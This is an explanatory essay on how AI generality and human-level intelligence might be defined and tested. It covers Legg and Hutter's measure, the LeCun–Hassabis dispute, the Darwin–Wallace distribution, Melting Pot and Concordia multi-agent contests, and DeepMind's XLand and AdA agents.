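For example, if each day is either sunny or rainy, there are eight possible sequences of three days. Suppose all eight are equally likely and the first two days were sunny. Two sequences remain, one with a sunny third day and one with a rainy third day. A program that predicts the same weather as the day before is right half the time, and so is a program that always predicts a change.

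This changes if the sequences are not equally likely. If three sunny days are four times as common as two sunny days followed by a rainy one, the program that predicts more of the same is right 80% of the time. Legg and Hutter answered the objection by arguing that their formula does not weight environments equally, so the theorem does not apply to it. They allowed that some other theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but they knew of none.

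The reply doesn't depend on the particular weights, 2^(−K). If simple patterns are at all more common than chance in the environments that matter, some systems can do better than others overall. But which system does best depends on the weights, and 2^(−K) doesn't measure how often anyone encounters a given environment. So the theorem doesn't rule out generality, but calling a system general is incomplete without specifying the range of environments and how much each one counts.

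The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong accepted that truly general intelligence is impossible. His post *General intelligence test* instead defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment. The tester should choose a problem outside the system's area of competence, without revealing it in advance. Armstrong doubted that conversation, as in Turing's imitation game, offers enough variety, because he thought a program with the data on the internet and some reasonably clever algorithms might converse as well as a person.

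In a sum like Υ, success in one environment can make up for failure in another. Armstrong's definition does not allow this, so it resembles the minimum score across a set of Atari games. Both systems in the three-environment example would fail to meet this definition. A single bad failure refutes a claim of generality in this sense, while successes on surprise problems can only make the claim more credible.

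The weak point is that Armstrong left the word "stupidly" undefined. One commenter on *General intelligence test* suggested that it means failing to achieve a substantial part of one's explicit goals. Another noted that people fail in new situations as ordinary as looking for a typo in an HTML file. Armstrong wrote that humans are stupid in many domains, and that whether to call them generally intelligent is a matter of taste and emphasis. A test for human-level AI could still use his idea by comparing a system's worst failures with those of people in the same situations.

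### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, holds that it is specialised. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general". LeCun and his co-authors respond to the post in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). By their account, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who agreed with him, think that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

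LeCun restated his position at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that humans are "extremely specialised" and think they are general only because they can't imagine problems they don't understand. In the paper, Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence, because they think humans have neither. They argue that even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a universal computer, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

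Hassabis's standard seems too weak to be useful, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any learning program. But the standard LeCun and his co-authors apply is too strict. Most of the functions they count are arbitrary lists of inputs and outputs with no pattern to learn, and being unable to handle them is hardly a limitation specific to human intelligence. Legg and Hutter left out incomputable environments partly because most of them have so little structure.

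Goldfeder and colleagues also cite Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. They say that he is good at chess only by human standards, since computers easily outplay him. But generality concerns how many different things people can learn to do, not how well they do them. Someone who learns both chess and plumbing to an ordinary standard is general up to that level of difficulty, even if specialised machines are better at each.

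### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that existing definitions either cover only what humans can do, and so are not truly general, or cover every computable task, which is not feasible. They put Legg and Hutter's definition in the second group. They reason that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each.

That argument assumes that every task needs its own share of resources. Legg and Hutter's basic agent applies the same few rules in every environment, so it does not need more resources for each additional one. Υ only ranks systems by their weighted total across environments, so it doesn't require mastery of all of them. The dilemma also disappears if generality is a matter of degree over a stated range of environments.

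Training a network on one task can still make it worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues point to this problem, known as negative transfer, and Gato's Atari scores are consistent with it. They also cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that made large gains in predicting protein structure by focusing on that problem alone. They expect a system that must also fold laundry to be worse at predicting protein structure than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts of its own. That exception makes their prediction hard to test, because they could attribute any general-purpose system's success to such parts.

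Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as a goal for the field. A system with this property could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. On this measure, a learning method like Agent57's would get credit for being able to learn so many games, but very little for its speed.

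This proposal drops the word "general" and no longer uses comparison with humans as the main measure, but a test still needs breadth. A system may adapt quickly to one kind of task and slowly to another, so its measured speed depends on which new tasks the tester picks. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the choice to tasks that have utility and leave the definition of utility to others. AI GameStore instead samples from games that people already play.

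## Tests built from other agents: the Darwin–Wallace distribution and Melting Pot

Legg and Hutter's formula covers environments that contain other agents, but it gives these environments almost no weight, because a program that simulates an intelligent agent is very long. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, wrote that evaluating intelligence this way might be like evaluating agents for Mars. They wanted to give more weight to environments that contain other agents with social abilities, and proposed a way to generate them. More realistic physics would not be enough, since a physically realistic world can still contain no other agents. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have since built tests with co-players and run AI systems on them.

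### The case for co-players

Unlike a scheduling puzzle, co-players can respond to a fixed solution and stop it from working. In Running with Scissors, a video game made for AI research, two players walk around a map collecting rocks, papers and scissors, then play rock-paper-scissors with what they have. Three rocks and one paper count as playing 75% rock and 25% paper. Collecting only paper works well against an opponent who favours rock, until the opponent notices and switches to scissors. A good player therefore watches what the opponent collects, and may pick up a few items to mislead them.

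Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the skills involved mind-reading (forming a mental model of another individual) and manipulation. Both are useful for cooperation as well as competition. In one of their examples, a predator and its prey each try to predict where the other will go, and the better predictor has the advantage. If both could model any computable behaviour, they would be unable to reach some decisions in finite time.

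When agents learn together, each agent's improvement creates a new problem for the others. Researchers call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum because the agents produce it themselves. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) saw its benefits in Running with Scissors and in a team game called King of the Hill. Agents that trained directly against a set of strong opponents often failed to learn how to beat them, while agents that trained against one another had an easier start because their opponents' skill rose along with their own.

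Comparing humans with other animals provides a separate argument. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite an experiment in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causality, but the children did better on social tasks. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) go further in *Melting Pot 2.0*, calling human perception, memory, attention and planning "nothing special for a mammal of our size". In their view, people stand out because of social abilities such as persuasion, teaching, keeping promises and maintaining norms.

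This is a good reason to include social tasks in a test for human-level AI, but not a reason to leave out physical ones. Children and chimpanzees share a working grasp of objects and space, so that grasp does not explain the difference between them, but a machine could lack it entirely.

### The Darwin–Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted co-players that were good at dealing with other agents but did not want to pick them by hand. Copying the surroundings of human adults or children would have tied the test to humans and made it useless for testing agents far beyond human intelligence. Instead, they defined a process in which agents survive according to their rewards, and named it after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who originated the theory of natural selection.

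1. Draw an environment μ and a population of m agents, π₁ to πₘ. The probability of a given combination is 2^(−K(μ)) · 2^(−K(π₁)) · … · 2^(−K(πₘ)), where K is again the length of the shortest program. Simple environments and simple agents are therefore the most likely.
2. Let every agent act and receive a reward between −1 and 1. Calculate R, each agent's average reward so far.
3. Remove each agent with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε. The number δ determines how much a poor average counts, and ε gives even a perfect agent a small chance of removal.
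4. Fill the empty places with newly drawn agents.
5. With a small probability c, replace the environment with a new one, but keep the agents.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. An agent with an average reward of 0.6 is removed with probability 0.5 × 0.4/2 + 0.01 = 0.11. For an agent with an average reward of −0.6, the probability is 0.5 × 1.6/2 + 0.01 = 0.41. If the averages stay the same, the better agent has a 56% chance of surviving five rounds and the worse one has a 7% chance.

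Changing the environment in step 5 prevents agents from surviving merely because they suit one environment. If c is 0.01, an environment lasts 100 rounds on average, and an agent that does well across many environments must do so mostly through how it handles other agents. All agents also have the same possible actions and observations, so none can win by having a stronger body.

The Darwin–Wallace distribution of degree i gives the probability of each combination of environment and agents after i rounds. Sophisticated co-players are very unlikely when i is small and become more likely as it grows, just as a mammal was much less likely to appear on Earth in the Precambrian than it is today. An agent's intelligence could then be defined as its expected reward in environments drawn from this distribution instead of Legg and Hutter's. Larger values of i and m make the definition more social.

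Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did not expect anyone to run this process. It would be intractable even with a computable substitute for K, and it leaves too many choices open, including c, the removal rule and the population size. Another difficulty is that agents do not reproduce, mutate or inherit anything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues left these out to isolate social adaptability from the rest of evolution. But if all replacements come from the original draw, the process can only keep the capable agents that happen to turn up, and an agent whose program is 30 bits longer than another's turns up about a billion times less often.

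Their practical substitute is artificial selection. A tester puts a first generation of agents of unknown intelligence into a shared environment and measures their average rewards. The best agents are likely to stay, the worst are likely to be removed, and some new ones join. Agents that pass one level become the co-players at the next, so the test gets harder as the agents improve. The test does not depend on human language and could continue beyond human ability, whereas Turing's imitation game always uses people as the co-players.

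Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledged that a highly intelligent agent might do worse at a low level than a less intelligent one. For example, an agent that expects others to bargain could do badly among agents that act almost at random. They suggested giving such an agent another chance at a higher level. But the first generation could also influence every later one. If the early survivors all happen to pass one another on the left, newcomers that pass on the right will keep colliding with them and lose their places, however capable they are. The paper reports no experiment showing how serious this problem is, and the researchers said that the value of their proposal would need theoretical or empirical support.

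### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot, the test suite that Leibo and colleagues introduced at DeepMind, uses other agents to reduce the work of making new tests. Building one new test environment for a single agent takes about as much work as designing a computer game. With several agents, a tester can make a new test by keeping the same world and changing the other agents in it, because each agent is part of the others' environment.

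Leibo and colleagues call the physical part of the world, including its map, objects and rules, a substrate. A scenario combines a substrate with a set of held-out co-players. The agents under test may practise in the substrate with one another for as long as their developers like. They first meet the held-out co-players in the test, during which they can't learn. The 2021 version of Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios on 21 substrates, for two to sixteen players. Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 250 scenarios on more than 50 substrates and allowed players to have different roles.

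In a substrate called Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, which grow poorly when a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns nothing directly, so each player has an incentive to leave it to others. One of the held-out co-players cleans only when others are cleaning. An agent trained only with co-players that always clean may wait for this one to start, in which case neither will get many berries.

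The suite varies the proportion of familiar and unfamiliar players. Leibo and colleagues justify this with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. In visitor mode, the tested agents are outnumbered by strangers and may need to adopt their customs. In resident mode, they are the majority and have to keep cooperating with one another when a few strangers arrive. The 2021 version also had scenarios in which every player was a copy of the same agent, to test what happens if everyone behaves as that agent does.

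In Allelopathic Harvest, a visitor might do well to conform. Sixteen players share 348 berry plants in three colours and can replant unripe berries in a different colour. At each step, a berry ripens with probability 0.000005 × b, where b is the number of plants of the same colour. This probability is 0.00058 when the colours are evenly split (b = 116) and 0.00174, three times as high, when all the plants are one colour. In one scenario, four visitors who prefer red join twelve residents who plant green. The visitors get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for a green one. They would earn more from an all-green field than from an evenly split one, even if every berry in the split field gave 2 points, because the green berries would ripen three times as fast. The visitors should therefore accept green once they have worked out that the others are planting it.

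The score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding their co-players. Leibo and colleagues rescaled it so that the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself. Unlike the human-normalised scores for Atari, this scale has no human reference, so a score of 1 does not mean an agent has reached human level.

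### What the agents failed to learn

Leibo and colleagues tested three reinforcement-learning methods: A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They also trained a prosocial variant of each to maximise the group's average reward instead of its own. Every agent trained for a billion steps. V-MPO had the highest average score, but all the methods had serious failures.

In Collaborative Cooking, where players prepare meals together in a kitchen, no method did better than random play even during training. Agapiou and colleagues tested V-MPO, OPRE and a revised version of A3C, and again found results close to random in the cooking substrates, as well as in Running with Scissors and a capture-the-flag game. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones. Its co-players were competent cooks, and it mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered.

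The prosocial agents often learned to cooperate with one another but not with strangers. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can settle for a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing. In Melting Pot's version, the prosocial variants of A3C and OPRE did about as well as the ordinary ones in training but scored closer to random in testing, because they had learned only to cooperate and the held-out co-players could take advantage of them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Neither selfishness nor cooperation works everywhere, so an agent has to judge which suits the situation.

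Division of labour caused another failure. In a substrate where players carry molecules between chemical reactions, OPRE agents did well together in training and in the other scenarios, but scored poorly when all the players were copies of one agent. Some agents had specialised in part of the work and relied on others to do the rest.

High scores could also mislead. In Coins, the random agent collected such large penalties that every trained agent looked good by comparison. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they saw that none had learned to cooperate.

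These results support the claim that success with familiar partners is poor evidence of success with new ones, but they concern only one kind of breadth. Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents for each of the 21 substrates, and an agent generally can't be moved between substrates because the observations and actions may differ. The suite is diverse, but each agent specializes in one familiar world, as in the Atari experiments. In XLand, by contrast, a single agent learned across many worlds, some of them with co-players. Melting Pot's held-out co-players have also finished learning, so they can react to the tested agents but can't develop new strategies against them. The suite therefore tests only part of the argument that co-players adapt.

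### A hard-coded winner

In 2023, 23 outside teams took part in a public contest using Melting Pot. *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers' report, describes the contest's purpose as testing how well agents adapt their cooperative skills to new partners in unforeseen situations. The final phase used 51 held-out scenarios.

The winning entry was a hard-coded policy tailored to particular substrates, according to the organisers' account cited in *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). This is possible because Melting Pot holds out the co-players but lets developers study the substrates. Tešić and colleagues also estimated how much each scenario depended on cooperative abilities. The top entries were more likely to score highly where those abilities weren't needed, while some lower-scoring agents seemed better at certain kinds of cooperation. The researchers concluded that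 at least one leading team may have focused on scenarios where cooperation was unnecessary.

A task is not social just because other agents are present. If an agent can earn most of its reward by ignoring its co-players, a developer can treat them as moving obstacles and write a fixed solution. A better test would need more scenarios in which ignoring co-players lowers an agent's reward, and substrates that the developers have not seen.

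### The Concordia contest

A later contest applied the same approach to agents built from language models. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) extended Legg and Hutter's definition to include a variety of co-players. They defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments and with a wide range of co-players. They included only goals that require finding opportunities for mutual gain.

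Concordia is a simulator in which everything happens in text. Agents read a description of their situation and write what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The 2024 contest used five kinds of situation:

- Friends choose a pub, although they have different favourites and one of the pubs may be closed.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
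- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy their own villagers.
- Contestants in a reality show talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

All teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not win by using a more powerful one. They wrote only the surrounding code, which could give the agent a memory, carry out calculations or guide its reasoning. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 held-out scenarios that changed the time, the place, the number of players and the co-players. Unlike the agents in Melting Pot, each entry had to handle all five kinds of situation.

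Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 was the highest. The average was 0.426, approaching 0.9 in one scenario but much lower in most others. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent, and many did significantly worse. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. A need for any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

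Several participants reported that their agents did much better on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this gap may indicate overfitting, meaning that developers had adjusted their agents to details of the public scenarios. The gap does not show how well the agents coped with new partners alone, because the settings had also changed.

A final round, in which the top five agents and the baseline played with one another, gives more direct evidence about partners. The organisers ranked them by Elo rating, which rises when an agent does better than others and falls when it does worse. Ratings average 1500 within each round, so they show how an agent compares with that group rather than its absolute skill.

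| Agent | Held-out scenarios, 26 agents | Final round, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The leader on the held-out scenarios, in2ai_megamind, fell to last place and finished below the baseline. Its developers had given it several "expert" personalities and a way to pick the best one to counter its opponents. The new winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the others while keeping track of its own expected profit. Two agents are too few to establish that looking for common ground works better with new partners.

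The rankings are also less certain than they look. The 24-point gap between these two agents on the held-out scenarios corresponds to the higher-ranked one winning only about 53% of comparisons. When Smith and colleagues recalculated the earlier results with four other ways of combining them, the eventual winner came anywhere from second to thirteenth. For the final round, three other methods put in2ai_megamind fourth instead of last, although all of them gave the same top three.

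The agents in the contest did not generalise reliably. The language model may be partly responsible, because it sometimes produced irrelevant text and participants often saw their agents say one thing and do another, but how much it contributed is unclear. Gemma 2 was a small, inexpensive model even in 2024, so the low scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The average score of 0.426 leaves much room for improvement, but it can't be compared with a human score because Smith and colleagues tested no people.

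### Social tasks with a simulated body

Text leaves out gestures, shared objects and everything else people do with their bodies. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed testing AI systems in simulated three-dimensional scenes, where they would meet artificial agents and people using virtual-reality equipment. The name comes from the Chinese word for "general". A task is a change from one set of states to another, such as from an empty cup to a full one. A state can include what somebody believes, so a social task might be to correct a person's mistaken belief about where an object is.

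The test would rate a system on vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning, with five levels for each. It would also rate the system's values, from basic survival to concern for a group. To observe these values, the tester gives no instructions and sees, for example, whether the system moves a cup that stands dangerously close to the edge of a table.

Peng and colleagues argue that no fixed number of tasks can make a system general. If 100 tasks are not enough, they reason, 101 will not be enough either. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap, so it seems better to treat generality as a matter of degree. They concede that a real test could use only finitely many of the unlimited tasks the platform is meant to generate. Their paper describes a design and reports no scores, so there is no evidence yet that the test distinguishes general systems from specialised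 ones.

### Whose company should count

A score in any of these tests depends on the co-players. Suppose a win in Running with Scissors counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An agent that always collects paper averages 1 against opponents that always collect rock and −1 against opponents that always collect scissors, so neither average is a good measure of its skill.

A mixture of opponents is a more useful test. If a third of them always collect rock, a third paper and a third scissors, an agent that always collects paper averages 0, no better than one that chooses at random. An agent that watches its opponent and responds can beat all three kinds and average 1. Testing with unfamiliar and varied co-players can therefore distinguish an agent that adapts from one that was lucky with its opponents.

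Someone still has to choose the mixture of co-players. Smith and colleagues based theirs on common patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only when others do. For a test of human-level AI, this is easier to justify than choosing agents by program length, because the aim is to find out how a system would manage among people. But simulated stubbornness may differ from human stubbornness, and the contest results don't show whether agents that do well with artificial co-players also do well with humans.

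The choice also becomes outdated. Leibo and colleagues planned to add newer and better agents to Melting Pot's held-out populations as learning methods improved. That should delay saturation, as the level-by-level test of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would. But a score of 0.6 against the agents of 2021 would not mean the same as 0.6 against stronger ones, so the tester would have to rerun the older systems to measure progress.

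### Capability without social skill

A more basic objection is that a system might be very capable without being social. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without interacting with other agents, and a system could work the same way in mathematics, engineering and much of medicine. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a growing consensus that intelligent systems must be social, but their evidence is mainly about how intelligence evolved in animals. Social skills are important for humans partly because people learn so much from one another. A language model can acquire much of the same knowledge from text without winning anyone's trust, so a machine may not need the social skills that human intelligence needed to develop.

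The objection is convincing against the claim that all intelligence must be social, but much weaker against using co-players in a test for human-level AI, because such a test is meant to cover the range of things people do. Teaching, selling, managing and caring for patients all depend on what other people want and believe. A system that excelled at everything except these could be extremely useful, and superhuman in some fields, but it would not match people across that range.

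Testers also need to separate social ability from the willingness to use it. An agent might understand its co-players and exploit them, or cooperate out of habit without understanding them. Melting Pot's main score counts only the tested agents' own rewards, so it can favour exploitative agents. When Leibo and colleagues also measured the co-players' rewards, they found that co-players earned more on average alongside prosocial agents, even though the prosocial agents themselves scored lower. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the two kinds of reward for the top 12 teams, and supports using more measures than the tested agents' average. A hospital choosing a system to negotiate its rotas would want both figures, since the system could score highly at the nurses' expense.

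## XLand: training one agent across varied worlds, games and co-players

An agent trained on one Atari game or one Melting Pot substrate is of little use anywhere else. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind tried to overcome this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) by training a single agent on millions of tasks and then testing it on tasks it had never seen. In 2023, a second DeepMind team measured how quickly such an agent learns a new task. Both projects are old by 2026 standards, but their agents learned nothing from text, so the effects of varied training are easier to see than in a language model.

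### A world, a game and co-players

The agents act in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space where every task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the starting layout of floors, ramps, objects and players. The game gives each player a goal built from simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something. Each co-player has its own way of behaving.

Suppose two players each want to hold either a purple sphere or a yellow one. If both spheres are visible, a player should usually go for the nearer one. If the co-player grabs the purple sphere and runs, the yellow one becomes the better choice. Some co-players attack on sight with a gadget that sends their victim back to the start, so a player facing them may do better by staying hidden. As in Melting Pot, changing the co-player creates a new problem in the same surroundings.

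An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent earns 1 point for every step its goal is satisfied. It sees a first-person picture and its own goal, but not the other players' goals.

Laird and colleagues had complained that the field had no measure of the diversity of tasks. Stooke and colleagues offer one for goals. They list every combination of relations that could hold, and define the distance between two goals as the share of combinations in which one earns a reward and the other doesn't. For example, "be near the yellow sphere" and "be near the purple sphere" involve two relations and so four combinations. The goals disagree in two of the four, so they are 0.5 apart. The measure shows that two goals differ, but it's a poor guide to whether they call for different skills. Changing the first goal to "be near the yellow sphere while seeing the opponent" moves it only 0.25, even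 though the agent must now keep track of another player, which it doesn't have to do when only the colour changes.

### Choosing tasks as the agent improves

Most randomly generated tasks teach an agent nothing, because they are far too hard or far too easy. Before training on a candidate task, the system therefore runs the agent on it ten times and compares the results with those of a player that acts at random. With thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as examples, it keeps the task only if

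1. the agent never scores above 450,
2. the agent beats the random player by at least 2 points every time, and
3. the random player averages less than 5.

The system would accept a task on which the agent scores between 20 and 60 points and the random player scores nothing. It would drop the task once the agent scored 500 points. If the agent can't score at all, the system rejects the task but may accept a similar one later, after the agent has learned more from other tasks.

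The thresholds also change during training. Several agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds, and a clearly better agent replaces a worse one, passing on its settings with small changes. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations in this way. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and that agent joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, agents earned rewards for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This rewarded them for interacting with objects before they could play the games well.

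Without this selection, the agent learned much less, even with access to the same variety of tasks. When the researchers removed the selection from a later generation and kept the rest of the method, the agent's score on its weaker games (the 10th percentile, explained below) fell by about 65%.

### Percentiles instead of an average

The XLand team wanted to prevent very high scores on some games from offsetting an agent's failures on others. They divided the agent's score on each game by the best score that a mixture of reference agents could get. Then they sorted the results and took 51 values, from the lowest up to the median. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on all 51 values and better on at least one.

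In the Atari section, system A scored 1000, 50, 20 and 10, and system B scored 110, 105, 100 and 100. B is better on the XLand measure because it scores higher at every percentile from the minimum to the median. A's score of 1000 doesn't count because it is above the median.

Because this standard is so strict, many agents can't be ranked against each other. An agent that scores 90% on 98 games and zero on the other two is neither better nor worse than one that scores 10% on all hundred, although almost anyone would prefer the first. The scores also don't show how an agent compares with people. A score of 100% means the agent matched DeepMind's other agents, which may have been far better or far worse than people.

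### What the agent could and couldn't do

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the final generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which is more than 800 years of play at the simulation's speed.

The main test combined 1,678 held-out pairs of world and game with seven co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The table shows how the best agent improved between the second generation and the fifth.

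| | Tasks with any reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two generations | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After five generations | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The first column hardly changes, because a single rewarded step out of 900 is enough to count. The 10th percentile is more informative. On nine tenths of the test games, the final agent reached at least 82% of the reference score. Stooke and colleagues found that the tasks on which it never scored were impossible even for a person. Some required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent pick up an object.

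The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them all out of training. The agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900. In one task it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation the world generator never produced. It threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. DeepMind cautioned that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurs consistently.

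The agent failed when its surroundings changed in other ways. When a chasm separated it from its target, it walked in and got stuck, presumably because no training world had contained a place it couldn't leave. It also failed when it needed to build several ramps instead of one. In another task, it had to lead a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player would follow it anywhere, but the agent never discovered this because it didn't test how the co-player behaved.

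The agent learned to lead the co-player after 100 million further steps of practice. On a selection of the hand-made tasks, the same amount of practice raised its average from 39% of the maximum to 77%, while a new agent given that much practice reached 9%. DeepMind describes this as 30 minutes of training, which is the computing time and equals about 154 days in the simulation. The experienced agent had already trained for 200 billion steps, so the comparison shows that broad training is much better than none, but not that it is better than narrow training of the same length.

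DeepMind's wording also makes the goals sound more open-ended than they were. It wrote that players receive "a text description of their goal", but the network receives a code that lists relations and objects. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* accepted that the agent receives goals but thought it misleading to say they were given in language. Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) object in *Avalon* that such explicit information severely limits the tasks XLand can express. No combination of the relations near, on, seeing and holding could express a goal such as keeping a calendar's owner happy.

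### Learning a new task in minutes

The first XLand agent knew the rules of every task, including new ones. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) made their agent discover some of the rules for itself. In their extended version of XLand, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The system can hide all or part of such a rule from the agent. The researchers estimate that this version allows at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

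The agent, called AdA, gets several tries at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The surroundings reset after every try, but AdA keeps its memory. Its network stays fixed during the test, so it can improve only by remembering what happened and acting on it. In one task it has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One pair of objects produces the cube, and another pair destroys what is needed to make it. AdA tries combinations at first, and in later tries collects the right objects more directly.

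The researchers compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-made tasks. After working through 23 practice tasks, each player attempted every test task with one, two, three, five or eight tries. With more tries, AdA's scores rose about as steeply as the players' scores, and more steeply on some tasks. Eight tries take just over five minutes at most, so the claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale seems fair for these tasks.

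This claim is about the speed of improvement, though, and AdA had far more preparation than the human players. It had trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play, in this one kind of environment. The players also complained of delays in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. People solved some tasks that AdA did not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that Bauer and colleagues describe as extremely rare in XLand.

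### Does more variety help?

In an experiment that comes close to a direct test of varied training, Bauer and colleagues trained some agents on a pool of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and others on a pool of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Among agents with networks of the same size, those trained on the larger pool did better on held-out tasks. The gain was especially clear at the 20th percentile, and greater for the larger of the two networks. The researchers suggest that large networks are particularly prone to overfitting smaller pools, even one of 200 million tasks.

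This is good evidence that more tasks help, but both pools came from the same generator. A larger pool of tasks isn't necessarily more diverse, as the thousand scheduling puzzles showed. The experiment doesn't show whether adding an entirely different kind of task, such as conversation, would have made AdA better at combining spheres and cubes.

Another experiment kept the number of tasks the same but varied their complexity, for instance by replacing flat ground with varied terrain. Enlarging the network helped less when the tasks were simple. However, each group of agents was tested only on the kind of task it had trained on, so the experiment does not show whether training in complex worlds helps in simple ones.

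Varied training tasks also did not help every agent. A network with an older type of memory, which compresses the past into a single running summary, failed to adapt to new tasks, while networks that could look back at particular past moments succeeded. As in the first XLand project, agents that practised on randomly chosen tasks did far worse than agents whose tasks matched their current ability. The researchers trained only one agent for each of these comparisons, although they report that results varied little between runs.

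A separate version of AdA learned to cooperate with a partner and improved over repeated tries on almost 90% of held-out tasks. It did much better with a copy of itself than with a partner that acted at random, and the pair sometimes divided the work. Success with a copy is weak evidence of how it would do with new partners, because some agents in Melting Pot cooperated well with one another but failed with strangers.

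Varied training can bring little benefit or even do harm when tasks have less in common. Albrecht and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had found weak or negative transfer between Atari games, which differ in their rules, pictures and scoring. XLand uses the same controls, physics and shapes throughout, so an agent can carry over much more from one task to the next. Training for breadth is therefore difficult, because the more two tasks differ, the less an agent can learn about one from practising the other.

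### SIMA 2 and generated worlds

Language models have changed the problem because they bring a great deal of knowledge about the world to a new environment. In late 2025 Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2, an agent built on its language model Gemini that can navigate and solve problems in several video games and other virtual worlds. In NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from the picture alone as "hard mode". He was open-minded about using SIMA 2 for robots, but said that the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

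DeepMind also placed SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that turns a written description into a scene an agent can explore. This removes one limit of XLand, whose generator could only rearrange the pieces its programmers had supplied. But a generated world comes without a goal or a score, so a person or another model has to decide what the agent should do there and whether it has done it.

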